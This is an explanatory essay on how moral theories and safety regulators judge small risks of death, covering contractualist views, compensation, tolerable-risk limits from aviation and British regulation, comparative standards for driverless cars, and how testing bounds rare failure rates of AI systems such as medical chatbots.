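Contractualism develops this idea of justification to each person into a general theory of right and wrong. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whose version is the best known, holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. To find such principles, a contractualist compares the complaints that individuals could make against each alternative and chooses the principle whose strongest individual complaint is the weakest. A person may complain only about what a principle does to her, and complaints from different people do not add up. Endörfer (2025) explains in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that, on this view, it would be wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, because none of the ten million has a complaint nearly as serious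 as his.

Contractualists disagree about how to compare people's complaints against risky acts. Ex ante contractualism compares people's prospects before the act, so each person's complaint is the harm discounted by its probability. Ex post contractualism compares the harms that people will suffer, without that discount. If an act is practically certain to kill somebody, that person's complaint counts in full before anyone acts, even though nobody knows who the person will be.

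*Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) discusses at length an example by Johann Frick in which the two versions give opposite answers. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and only one of two vaccines can be made. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Beforehand, every child has reason to prefer Vaccine 2, so it is the right choice under the ex ante version. But about 1,000 children will then die, and each death is a graver complaint than any child's paralysed leg. Under the ex post version, the right choice is therefore Vaccine 1, which leaves a million children with a paralysed leg. Most people find this conclusion very hard to accept.

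The ex ante version clearly supports replacing the doctors. The switch halves each person's risk, so nobody could complain about it, and everyone could complain if the service kept the doctors.

The ex post version does not forbid the switch, but it has more trouble justifying it. If the service switches, eight people can complain that they die when they would have lived. If it keeps the doctors, eighteen people can say the same. Each complaint is about a death, and complaints do not add up, so the two sides are tied. Scanlon lets numbers break such a tie. If eight deaths counted the same as eighteen, the additional ten people could object that their lives had made no difference to the decision. Endörfer uses this argument to explain why ambulances may break traffic rules even if they occasionally run someone over, provided that they save more people than they kill.

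Contractualists disagree about the tie-break, and it does look like a disguised way of adding up complaints. Kauppinen adopts a compromise, inspired by the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, that openly adds up harms across people but leaves out any that are too small compared with the gravest harm at stake. This means comparing 20 deaths with 10 in the screening example, and it still forbids killing someone to cure headaches.

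The two versions of contractualism give different answers if the benefit is something less than a life. Suppose the tool saved nobody, missing the same 20 cases as the doctors and eight more, but gave every patient a result within minutes instead of three weeks. Many people would accept an extra risk of 8 in a million to avoid three weeks of worry, so the ex ante version may well permit the tool. The ex post version forbids it, because eight more people die and the most anyone else gains is being spared three weeks of worry.

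### Objections to the two versions

Critics of the ex ante version say it treats ignorance as if it were safety. Sophia Reibetanz Moreau imagined a hundred labourers about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine. Only you can remove it, but going out will certainly give you pneumonia. If you don't, one labourer is certain to suffer an injury ten times as bad. Under the ex ante version, each labourer's complaint counts for only 1% of that injury, which is a tenth of your pneumonia, so you may leave the mine where it is. Reibetanz Moreau objects that somebody will certainly step on it, and that not knowing who is no reason to care less about him.

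Frick replies with the case of Clara, a child who chooses between the two vaccines only for herself. She would sensibly take Vaccine 2, and if she were unlucky she would have no complaint. Giving Vaccine 2 to a million children gives each of them the same gamble. The only difference is that somebody is now certain to lose. Frick argues that treating this as an extra complaint combines the complaints of different people, which contractualism does not allow.

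This reply is convincing when everybody faces the same gamble with the same stake, as the children do. Clara would not risk being blown up for a stranger's convenience, so the reply is less convincing for the mine, where the labourers bear a risk to spare somebody else pneumonia.

A second objection concerns schemes that improve everyone's prospects but turn out terribly for a few people. A lottery that forced a few people into painful and dangerous medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects, if it advanced medicine enough. Frick answers by testing each stage of a scheme separately and requiring that each act be justifiable to each person at the time of the act. The lottery fails because the experimenters could not justify the experiment to the unwilling subject in front of them. The screening tool passes because nobody knows at any stage that any particular patient is one of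 the eight.

But this answer gives a developer a reason not to look for groups at higher risk. As long as it does not investigate, each patient's known risk remains 10 in a million and nobody can object. If it finds the 20,000 patients whose scans the software is prone to misread, their known risk rises to one in 2,500 and their complaint outweighs everyone else's. An ex ante contractualist can reply that users of a risky technology owe people due care, which includes looking for such groups. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a more fundamental change, which is to discount complaints only for objective risk, the chance that actually exists in the world, and not for our ignorance.

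That change could matter a great deal for software. A child's reaction to a vaccine may be a matter of real chance, but many programs give the same answer whenever they get the same scan. Once such a patient's scan exists, it may already be settled whether the tool will misread it, even though nobody knows. On this reading the eight have nearly undiscounted complaints, but so do the eighteen if their doctors' mistakes are just as fixed. The view then faces much the same tie as the ex post version.

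The ex ante version can also give too much weight to people whose danger is already known. In another of Frick's cases, a miner called Gareth is trapped and will die without a costly rescue. The same money could reduce the other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. If there are 100 other miners, this would save two of them on average, and many people would still rescue Gareth. If there are a million, it would save 20,000. On the ex ante version, we should still rescue Gareth, because none of the other miners would lose more than two percentage points of safety. Frick concludes that contractualism covers only part of morality, and that the number of lives can outweigh what we owe to Gareth. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) recommends an amended ex post view instead.

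The usual objection to the ex post version is that it forbids too much. Air travel, building work and ordinary traffic all kill people, and few of those who benefit from these activities would lose anything as serious as a life if they stopped. In *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018), Sune Holm argues only that the ex post version is still "a live option". Suikkanen credits Holm and others with the reply that these activities also save lives and prevent other serious burdens, so banning them would create grave complaints too. This reply works for ambulances and for the tool that saves 18 people, but it is much weaker for leisure flights.

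Endörfer limits the prohibition to harms that are practically certain to happen to someone, and treats this as equivalent to each of n people facing a risk of about 1/n. But if each of n people faces a risk of 1/n, the chance that at least one is harmed is 63%, as with a million uses that each carry a one-in-a-million risk. For that chance to reach 95%, the risk to each person would have to be about 3/n.

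The limit also makes the verdict depend on how many people count as one case. The tool that saves time but no lives would have about an 8% chance of killing anyone in a clinic of 10,000 patients, and would almost certainly kill someone in a service of a million. It would be odd if a small clinic could use a program that a national service could not. A contractualist can avoid this because the theory judges general principles, not single decisions. A principle that lets every clinic use the tool will lead to deaths, however small each clinic is.

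Endörfer is willing to accept much of the remaining strictness. He suggests that perhaps we should not route planes over people's homes unless we can compensate anyone injured by falling debris.

### Suikkanen's combination

Suikkanen tries to keep the undiscounted complaints of the ex post version while avoiding its verdict on the vaccines. He adds that a person can object to having lived under a risk, whether or not the harm occurred. If Jones plays Russian roulette with Smith and the gun does not fire, Smith still has a serious complaint. If it fires, Smith has two complaints, one about the death and one about the risk, which together make a stronger one. Combining them does not break the rule against adding up different people's complaints, because both belong to Smith.

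With Vaccine 1, each child can complain about the paralysed leg and about having faced certain paralysis. With Vaccine 2, an unlucky child can complain about dying and about having faced a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. If complaints about risk carry enough weight, a child's two complaints under Vaccine 1 together outweigh the unlucky child's two under Vaccine 2, and Vaccine 2 is the right choice after all.

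The screening example suits this view better than the vaccines do. A patient who dies after being screened by the doctors can complain of a death and a 20-in-a-million risk, while one who dies after being screened by the tool can complain of a death and a 10-in-a-million risk. The complaints differ only in the size of the risk, which supports using the tool without any need to count victims.

The vaccines are a harder case for Suikkanen's theory. The child with the paralysed leg has to count the paralysis both as a harm and as a risk that was certain to come true, which looks like double counting. There is also no independent measure of how much weight a complaint about risk should have. Suikkanen presents it as an advantage that some version of his theory will give the right verdicts, whatever they are. But this means that no one can use the theory to work out which verdicts are right. A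 hospital would have to decide how much eight deaths matter before it could choose which version to use.

### Whether victims are owed compensation

Many contractualists think that a risky practice is easier to justify if it compensates its victims. Compensation need not imply wrongdoing, and blame for a particular death is a separate question. Endörfer takes the case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from a passing plane. Ten million people live under the flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of such an injury. Suppose that $500,000 would make up for the loss. The airlines could pay each victim that sum, or pay everyone under the flight paths 50 cents in advance and the victims nothing more. Either scheme would cost $5 million on average and give each person an expected 50 cents.

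The ex ante version of contractualism compares only people's prospects, so it seems to have no reason to prefer the first scheme. Yet it would be callous to tell Jeb, who has lost his arm, that he has already been paid his 50 cents. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection. The ex post version avoids it because it doesn't discount the loss of Jeb's arm for its low probability, so only a payment that makes up for the loss answers his complaint.

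An ex ante contractualist might reply that people are cautious and would rather be insured. Endörfer answers that a larger advance payment, such as $10,000, would persuade them to give up the insurance. Payments of that size would cost $100 billion, or $1,000 for each of the 100 million passengers. Any passenger could reasonably object to paying that much when compensating the victims would cost only five cents each. But most people would probably give up insurance against a one-in-a-million risk for a few dollars. Paying them $2 each would cost each passenger 20 cents, so Endörfer's objection to ex ante contractualism stands.

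Another reply is that everyone has a duty to help an injured man, whatever scheme was in force. Endörfer responds with a dilemma. If the duty requires only first aid, Jeb is still much worse off than he needs to be. If it requires as much as full compensation, the ex post version can also permit air travel, and the ex ante version loses its main advantage of forbidding less. The second half of the dilemma does not hold for fatal risks, where the ex post version remains stricter because no amount of help makes up for being dead.

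The screening service has this problem because it can pay the families of its victims but not the victims themselves. Paying $1 million for each of the eight would come to $8 per patient screened. The callous alternative would be to take $8 off every patient's bill and tell the families that the matter was settled. Endörfer uses Nozick's definition of full compensation, a payment that leaves someone no worse off than she would otherwise have been. By that standard, the service owes nothing for the two patients who would have died anyway. To tell these two apart from the eight, the service could mix the ten scans in with others and have doctors read them without knowing the outcome.

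Compensating people for harm does not make every risk acceptable. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets people fire a partly loaded revolver at strangers' legs as long as they pay for the damage. Both versions of contractualism reject this rule because the conduct is objectionable in itself. Similarly, if a service could cheaply prevent some of the eight deaths, for instance by having doctors check the scans on which the tool is least certain, paying the families would not justify letting those deaths happen. A patient could reasonably reject any policy that exposes her to more risk than is needed to provide the same benefit.

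### Rounding small wrongs to zero

Small probabilities are a problem for theories of rights, and a worse one for people who think that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong however much good they do. If the rule against killing covers only acts that are sure to kill, it permits a 99% chance of killing someone, but if it covers any chance at all, it forbids driving to the supermarket.

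*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) argues for building absolute rules into AI systems and proposes a way to keep them from forbidding acts that carry only a tiny risk of breaking them. The system works out the expected wrong of an act, which is the probability of breaking the duty multiplied by how serious the breach would be. It then rounds the result to the nearest multiple of a number that depends on the context. If the options are equal after rounding, it chooses the one with the best expected consequences. The expected wrong of driving to the supermarket rounds to zero, so an ordinary reason for going is enough.

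Other philosophers have proposed rounding small probabilities down to zero instead. Barrington objects that this would treat a tiny risk of killing one person and the same tiny risk of killing a billion as equally unimportant. If we multiply the probability by the severity before rounding, the second risk can still count.

Barrington acknowledges an odd consequence. Ronnie aims a revolver at Amber, knowing that one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next to fire, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will let many other people die. If any other chamber is next, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. If Ronnie knew he was in the first case, the rule against killing would stop him. If he knew he was in the second, he would have no reason to frighten her. He should therefore hold back in either case. But when he doesn't know which case he is in, the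 1% risk of killing her may round to zero, and he should pull the trigger. Barrington accepts this result, explaining that Ronnie is uncertain enough for the duty not to kill to no longer apply, but not so uncertain that he loses his reason to act, which is the chance of saving many people.

The theory's implications for the screening depend on whether a missed diagnosis counts as a killing. Suppose first that it does when a doctor would have found the case the tool missed, and that failing to save someone breaks no absolute duty. Suppose also that the service rounds expected killings to the nearest hundredth. One scan carries 0.000008 expected killings, which rounds to zero, so the tool may read it. The same is true of every later scan, yet after a million scans about eight people are dead. Barrington recognises that one forbidden act could be split into many permitted ones, and suggests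 rounding more strictly as an agent takes more risks. But if the service adds up its expected killings, the total reaches 0.005 at the 625th patient and no longer rounds to zero. The tool would then have to stop, even though carrying on would save more people than it killed.

If every fatal misreading counts as a killing, whether by a doctor or by the tool, then the doctors kill 20 patients and the tool kills 10, so across a million patients the theory favours the tool. The verdict then depends far less on rounding than on whether removing a doctor who would have found the disease is more like killing the patient or more like failing to save her. The proposal does not settle that question.

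## How rare a severe failure must be

Moral theories differ on when a small risk of killing someone is permissible, and none gives a figure. Regulators need one, because someone has to decide how rare a fatal failure must be before an aircraft flies or a chemical plant opens.

A tolerable risk is one that a society or regulator accepts in return for a benefit, provided that someone keeps it under control. The tolerable level varies widely with the activity. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts the risk of dying on a commercial jet in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights, which is more than 30,000 times lower. The same report notes that the Wright brothers accepted far more danger than any airline passenger would today, and that a limit that is too strict may stop a useful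 technology from developing.

### The risk matrix and aviation's one in a billion

Engineers often compare risks on a risk matrix, a grid with the severity of a harm along one side and its yearly probability along the other. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a December 2025 essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, explains how oil refineries use one. The essay was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Engineers round each probability to a power of ten and sort injuries into classes such as first aid, hospital treatment, lasting disability and death. The colour of the cell determines the response. A company may shut down the plant over a red risk, but it may tolerate an orange one for a time if it watches the risk closely and has scheduled a repair. Very roughly, a well-run company routinely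 accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of one death from a single source.

The rounding makes a matrix quick to use but hides large differences. If one cell covers probabilities from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 and accidents that kill between one and ten people, the expected deaths within it range from 0.001 to 0.1. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that when the most severe risks are also the rarest, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. We should expect the most severe failures of a well-made AI system to be its rarest.

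Aviation attaches explicit numbers to the grid. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for makers of large aircraft, gives these limits:

| Class of failure | Effect on people on board | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
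| Catastrophic | Many deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The one in a billion goes back to British regulators' work on Concorde. In the 1960s they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, so a new design should cause fewer than one per 10 million hours. Adding up every possible fault to check this turned out to be impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share:

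10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The one-in-a-billion limit is thus an old accident rate adjusted by two round guesses. It applies to each way of failing, not to the aircraft as a whole. If a fleet flew 10 million hours a year and really had 100 such faults, each exactly at the limit, it would average one catastrophe a year. The FAA warns that the figures are not accident-rate goals. A calculated probability below one in a billion does not satisfy the rule if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Generally, no single fault may be able to cause a catastrophe.

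### The British limits and the duty to do more

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, bases its limits on the risk to a person instead of the failure rate of equipment. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which HSE published in 2001, treats a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year as unacceptable for almost any group of workers. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. A risk below 1 in a million a year is "broadly acceptable" for both groups. A risk between these limits is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable.

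HSE defends the one-in-a-million figure by comparing it with other dangers. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's risk of dying from all causes is about 1 in 100 a year, so an extra one in a million adds very little. Electricity kills people at about that rate, but saves many more through light, heating and life-support machines.

These numbers are guidelines, and the upper limits rarely constrain employers in practice. In 1999/2000 the death rate in British construction was 1 in 21,438, far below the limit for workers. The duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable matters more. Under the 1949 judgment in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

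HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, applied this duty to sites with large stocks of dangerous chemicals. It included two questions for the operator to answer, "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" To help judge the answers, it gave a value of about £1.65 million, in 2008 prices, for preventing one death. It also reported a suggestion that, for risks near the upper limit, an operator should spend up to ten times the value of the benefit.

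The screening tool misses a fatal disease in 10 patients per million. If each patient has one scan a year, this is ten times the broadly acceptable level, so the duty applies. If having doctors check the scans on which the tool is least certain would save two lives a year, the benefit would be worth £3.3 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test would require the check only if it cost less than that, but with a factor of ten the service would have to pay up to £33 million. According to the guidance, nobody had settled how the factor should rise with the risk, so it is open to argument whether the service must pay for a check that costs between those two sums.

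This framework draws on both sides of the moral debate. The ceiling protects each person regardless of the total benefit, and below it the regulator weighs costs against lives saved.

### Safety integrity levels

An engineer who designs an emergency shut-off valve needs a target for its reliability. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets such targets, called safety integrity levels (SILs). The engineer estimates how often the accident would happen without the valve and divides that by the frequency they decide is tolerable. The result is the factor by which the valve must reduce the risk. IEC (2022), an overview by the International Electrotechnical Commission, gives the range of risk-reduction factors for each level, and a glossary by the software company itemis gives the matching failure rates.

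| Level | Risk reduction factor | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The third column is for equipment that has to act no more than once a year, as HSE explains, and the last is for equipment that acts more often or all the time.

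In an IEC example, a machine without protection would kill someone about once in ten years. A safety function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 brings this down to once in 800 years. If the same worker always stands next to the machine, his risk is 1 in 800 a year, which is still above the British limit of 1 in 1,000. Reducing his risk to one in a million a year would take a factor of 100,000, the top of SIL 4.

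These failure rates should not be applied directly to AI. According to itemis, they cover random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out. For mistakes in specifications and software, the standard instead prescribes how careful the development process must be. A trained model does not wear out, and its wrong answers are closer to software mistakes.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers should still try to quantify software's reliability. Suppose an accident happens if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup fail together. C fails once in 100,000 times and the backup once in 100. Engineers who assume the program almost never fails will spend their money on C. But if the program also fails once in 100 times, independently of the backup, the two fail together once in 10,000 times. That is ten times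 as often as C fails, so the money should go to the program or its backup. Even an estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten would prevent this mistake.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

HSE has a separate limit for disasters. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of the oil and gas installations on Canvey Island in the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

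To extend the limit to other accidents, HSE assumed that the permitted frequency falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises, so an accident that kills 500 or more may happen at most once in 50,000 years. Multiplying deaths by frequency gives 0.01 a year in both cases, so the larger accident counts for more only because it kills more people. The Netherlands long used a steeper guideline for chemical sites, under which an accident ten times as deadly had to be a hundred times as rare.

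The argument for this extra strictness is that a disaster does harm beyond the deaths it causes. It can wreck a community, overwhelm its hospitals and destroy confidence in the regulator. But the extra strictness can also lead to more deaths. If a regulator has enough money to prevent either 60 separate deaths or one accident that would kill 50, giving the accident extra weight may lead it to prevent the accident, and ten more people would die. HSE itself moved towards counting expected deaths after researchers questioned giving larger accidents an explicit extra penalty.

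If we consider only the deaths, the argument against extra weight seems stronger. But shared software is a separate reason to be strict. When accidents are scattered, engineers can learn from the first few and prevent the rest, but a flaw that causes accidents in every copy in the same week may give no warning.

It is also unclear what counts as one accident. Suppose a faulty update makes a medical chatbot recommend a fatal dose, and 50 patients in 50 towns die within a week. The British limit was meant for explosions and clouds of poison gas, and HSE cautions against applying it to very different risks. Yet the deaths would share one cause, and most people would surely see them as a single disaster.

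### From a yearly limit to a single consultation

A yearly limit says nothing about a single answer until we know how often people ask. If someone consults a system N times a year, and each consultation has a small probability p of a fatal error, her added risk of death is about N × p a year. To keep this below one in a million with 100 consultations a year, we need

p < 10⁻⁶ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁸.

A fatal error may therefore occur at most once in 100 million consultations. The answer changes with the number of uses and with the limit:

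| Consultations per person per year | To stay below one in a million a year | To stay below 1 in 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 3,650 (ten a day) | 1 in 3.65 billion | 1 in 36.5 million |

A fatal error here is one that actually causes a death. If one severe error in 50 did so, the stricter limit would allow the person with 100 consultations a year one severe error per 2 million consultations.

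The figure is also an average over all consultations. If only one of her 100 questions each year is about something dangerous, such as chest pain, the system can get that kind of question fatally wrong once in a million times and still meet the overall figure. That target is still demanding, but it is a hundred times less strict than the overall figure and much more informative.

With a billion users, a system at the limit would still kill 1,000 people a year. If all the fatal errors fell on 1% of the users, each of them would face a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, which is the British ceiling for the public. HSE found a similarly unequal risk with domestic gas. The average risk was 1 in 1,510,000 a year, below the broadly acceptable level, but tenants whose landlords skipped safety checks were in greater danger, so HSE responded with targeted enforcement and publicity.

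### Safer than which person?

A fixed limit does not account for the risk people already faced without the machine. According to MIRI, the average American has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a car crash each year. Driverless cars that halved this risk would save many lives but still leave it at 1 in 20,000, fifty times the broadly acceptable level. Banning them for exceeding that level would be perverse. Many people therefore prefer a comparative standard, under which a machine is safe enough if it does better than people.

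Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation made the best-known case for a low safety requirement in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They modelled US road deaths in hundreds of possible futures that differed in how quickly driverless cars spread and improved. In each future they compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Over the long term, waiting did not reduce deaths in any of the futures, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

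If human drivers cause 40,000 deaths a year, and cars that are 10% safer do a quarter of the driving instead, they save 1,000 lives a year. At that rate, saving half a million lives would take 500 years. Saving that many lives sooner therefore depends on early release making the cars spread sooner or improve faster, for example because developers learn from real traffic. If developers could learn just as much from simulation and supervised testing, delaying release would lead to far fewer additional deaths.

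Early release could also backfire. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors gave up the taxi business the following year. A crash like this can delay a technology by years, even if its overall record is good. A developer may also find it hard to show that a margin as small as 10% exists.

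The average driver is also a low standard because the average includes people who are drunk or half asleep. Suppose drunk drivers cover 1% of the miles and cause 30% of the deaths. Sober drivers would then cause deaths at about 71% of the average rate per mile. A self-driving car that is 10% safer than average would be about 27% more dangerous than a sober driver, so a careful person who switched to it would make the roads more dangerous.

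Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher bar. The government must write safety principles that aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This standard could exclude useful machines. On the figures above, a car that is 20% safer than average would fail, although it would prevent a fifth of the deaths on the miles it took over from a typical mix of drivers. In medicine, a careful specialist may not be available, and in the NOHARM study inaction was potentially more harmful than any model's advice.

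Comparing the system with the practice it would actually replace avoids both problems. A driverless taxi that takes a drunk man home needs only to drive more safely than he would. If the taxi draws passengers away from buses, it should be compared with buses, which are much safer than cars. This standard tracks the number of deaths more closely than the other two, but it is harder to apply because nobody knows in advance which journeys people will switch. It also lets a hospital with careless doctors install error-prone software, as long as the software is safer than they are.

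The British duty to keep reducing risk would answer that last objection. The hospital could justify introducing the software if it did better than current practice, but would still have to make every further improvement whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Combined with a ceiling on the risk to any one person, this seems a better rule than a fixed number or a human benchmark alone.

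### How much safer the public wants machines to be

Surveys find that most people would not be satisfied with a small improvement on human drivers. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people to judge traffic risks, either from self-driving vehicles or from vehicles with human drivers. The researchers then calculated which accident frequencies the two groups would accept equally. People would tolerate self-driving vehicles only if they were four to five times as safe as vehicles with human drivers. Half the respondents wanted a risk about a hundred times lower than the current one. Perhaps by coincidence, a hundredfold reduction from 1 in 10,000 gives one in a million, the level that British regulators call broadly acceptable.

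Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan traced the extreme demands to two psychological biases in three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants, published in 2021. People distrust algorithms, and most believe that they drive better than average. Michael Nees found the same belief in an online survey of US drivers in 2019. Most of them wanted a self-driving car to be safer than they considered themselves before they would ride in one, buy one or allow it on public roads. People who believe they drive better than average may therefore reject a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver.

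These answers are weak evidence about exact numbers, because the questions were hypothetical and few people can intuitively grasp the difference between one death in 10 million journeys and one in 100 million. But the demand for a margin isn't just bias. A sober driver can lower her own risk by being careful, and she gives up that control when she gets into a driverless car. Pedestrians near the car are exposed to its risks without having chosen them.

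Turning the survey results into law would, however, lead to avoidable deaths. A car twice as safe as human drivers would fail a test that required it to be four times as safe. With 40,000 deaths a year, keeping such cars from a quarter of the driving would result in 5,000 more deaths annually than allowing them.

### When nobody knows the probability

All these standards require an estimate of how often the system fails, which may not exist for new uses of AI. Regulators then turn to precaution. Under the United Nations' 1992 version of this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage.

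HSE applies the principle beyond environmental risks when two conditions hold. There must be good reason to think that serious harm could occur, such as a plausible explanation of how it would happen or a resemblance to something known to be dangerous. The risk must also be too uncertain for anyone to assess with enough confidence in the usual way. Assessors then construct a credible bad scenario and regulate as if it were true. For instance, they may assume that a chemical suspected of causing cancer does cause it. They do not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, although a long and thorough search that finds nothing is some evidence of that.

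Suppose a chatbot advises patients on doses, and its tests cannot rule out a fatal error rate of 1 in 100,000 consultations. If the regulator assumes this rate, a patient who consults the chatbot 100 times a year faces a 1 in 1,000 risk of death that year, ten times the ceiling for the public. The precautionary response would be to restrict the chatbot until better evidence is available, perhaps by having a pharmacist confirm every dose.

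The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing, because every option has risks. For example, a patient who cannot reach a pharmacist may take the wrong dose without a chatbot's help. This is a good objection to banning a system only because its failure rate is unknown. It is a weaker objection to restrictions that impose little burden, and it doesn't excuse a developer who could find out the rate and has not tried.

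Few rules for AI give a figure for acceptable risk, and the clearest exception concerns driving. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles suggests a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in 10 million hours, as an indicative criterion for putting them on the market. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. Someone who spent 300 hours a year in such a car, and bore all of that risk herself, would face a risk of death of about 1 in 33,000 a year, which is within the British tolerable region. The EU's AI Act gives no figure. It requires developers of high-risk systems to reduce the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after all protective measures, until it is "judged to be acceptable".

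No developer appears to have set a limit on fatal errors per consultation for a general-purpose chatbot. In December 2025 the engineer writing for MIRI knew of no major AI laboratory that had published even a concrete estimate of the residual risk from its work.

The available numbers for much larger AI disasters are forecasts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. On average, the experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion, so the percentages are not probabilities of mass death and cannot be compared with a limit on deaths per year.

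## What testing can and cannot show about rare failures

A limit such as one fatal error in 100 million consultations is useful only if somebody can check whether a system meets it. If testers run a system many times and count its failures, a system that meets the limit will usually have none, but a much worse system may also have none if the test is short.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system goes through n independent trials without a failure. If it fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out every value of p that would give a clean run less than a 5% chance. The borderline value is the 95% upper confidence bound, meaning the highest failure rate that the results do not rule out at that level of confidence. It satisfies

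(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. A hospital that tries a program on 1,000 patients and sees no severe error can rule out rates above 3 in 1,000 but nothing lower. A perfect score on the 100 cases of the NOHARM study would leave a bound of about 3%. To show that a chatbot makes at most one fatal error in 100 million consultations, its developer needs 300 million consultations without one, and more if any fatal errors turn up:

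| Fatal errors seen in n consultations | 95% upper bound | Consultations needed to show one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 780 million |

The 95% means that a system whose true rate lay exactly at the limit would pass the test only one time in twenty. This figure is easy to misread as the probability that the system is safe. Even a system with a true rate one-tenth of the limit has a 26% chance of failing the test by making at least one fatal error in 300 million consultations.

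Those consultations must resemble real ones, and somebody has to judge every answer correctly. At one minute per answer, a doctor would need about 2,500 working years. An automatic grader is faster, but if it misses half of the fatal errors, the bound doubles. False alarms are a smaller problem, because a grader that wrongly flagged one good answer in a million would leave doctors with only about 300 to check.

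Some assumptions make the task far smaller. If fatal errors occur only on the one question in 100 that is about something dangerous, the developer can test on dangerous questions alone and needs 3 million of them. If one severe error in 50 causes a death, the developer can count severe errors instead, and 60,000 dangerous questions without a severe error are enough. A large company could run that test, but its result depends on the assumptions being right. If one severe error in five were fatal, instead of one in 50, the developer would need 600,000 questions.

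### A million years of testing

Aircraft engineers faced this problem well before chatbot developers did. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so the first failure would take about 1.14 million years to appear if one unit were tested, and 114 years if 10,000 units were tested at the same time.

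Even these figures are optimistic, because they give the average wait for one failure, and one failure is very little to base an estimate on. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the requirement would take a run without failures three times as long, or about 3.4 million years for one unit. The FAA's limit for catastrophic failures, one per billion flight hours, is ten times less strict, but a fleet that flew 10 million hours a year would still need 300 years without a catastrophe to show that it met the limit.

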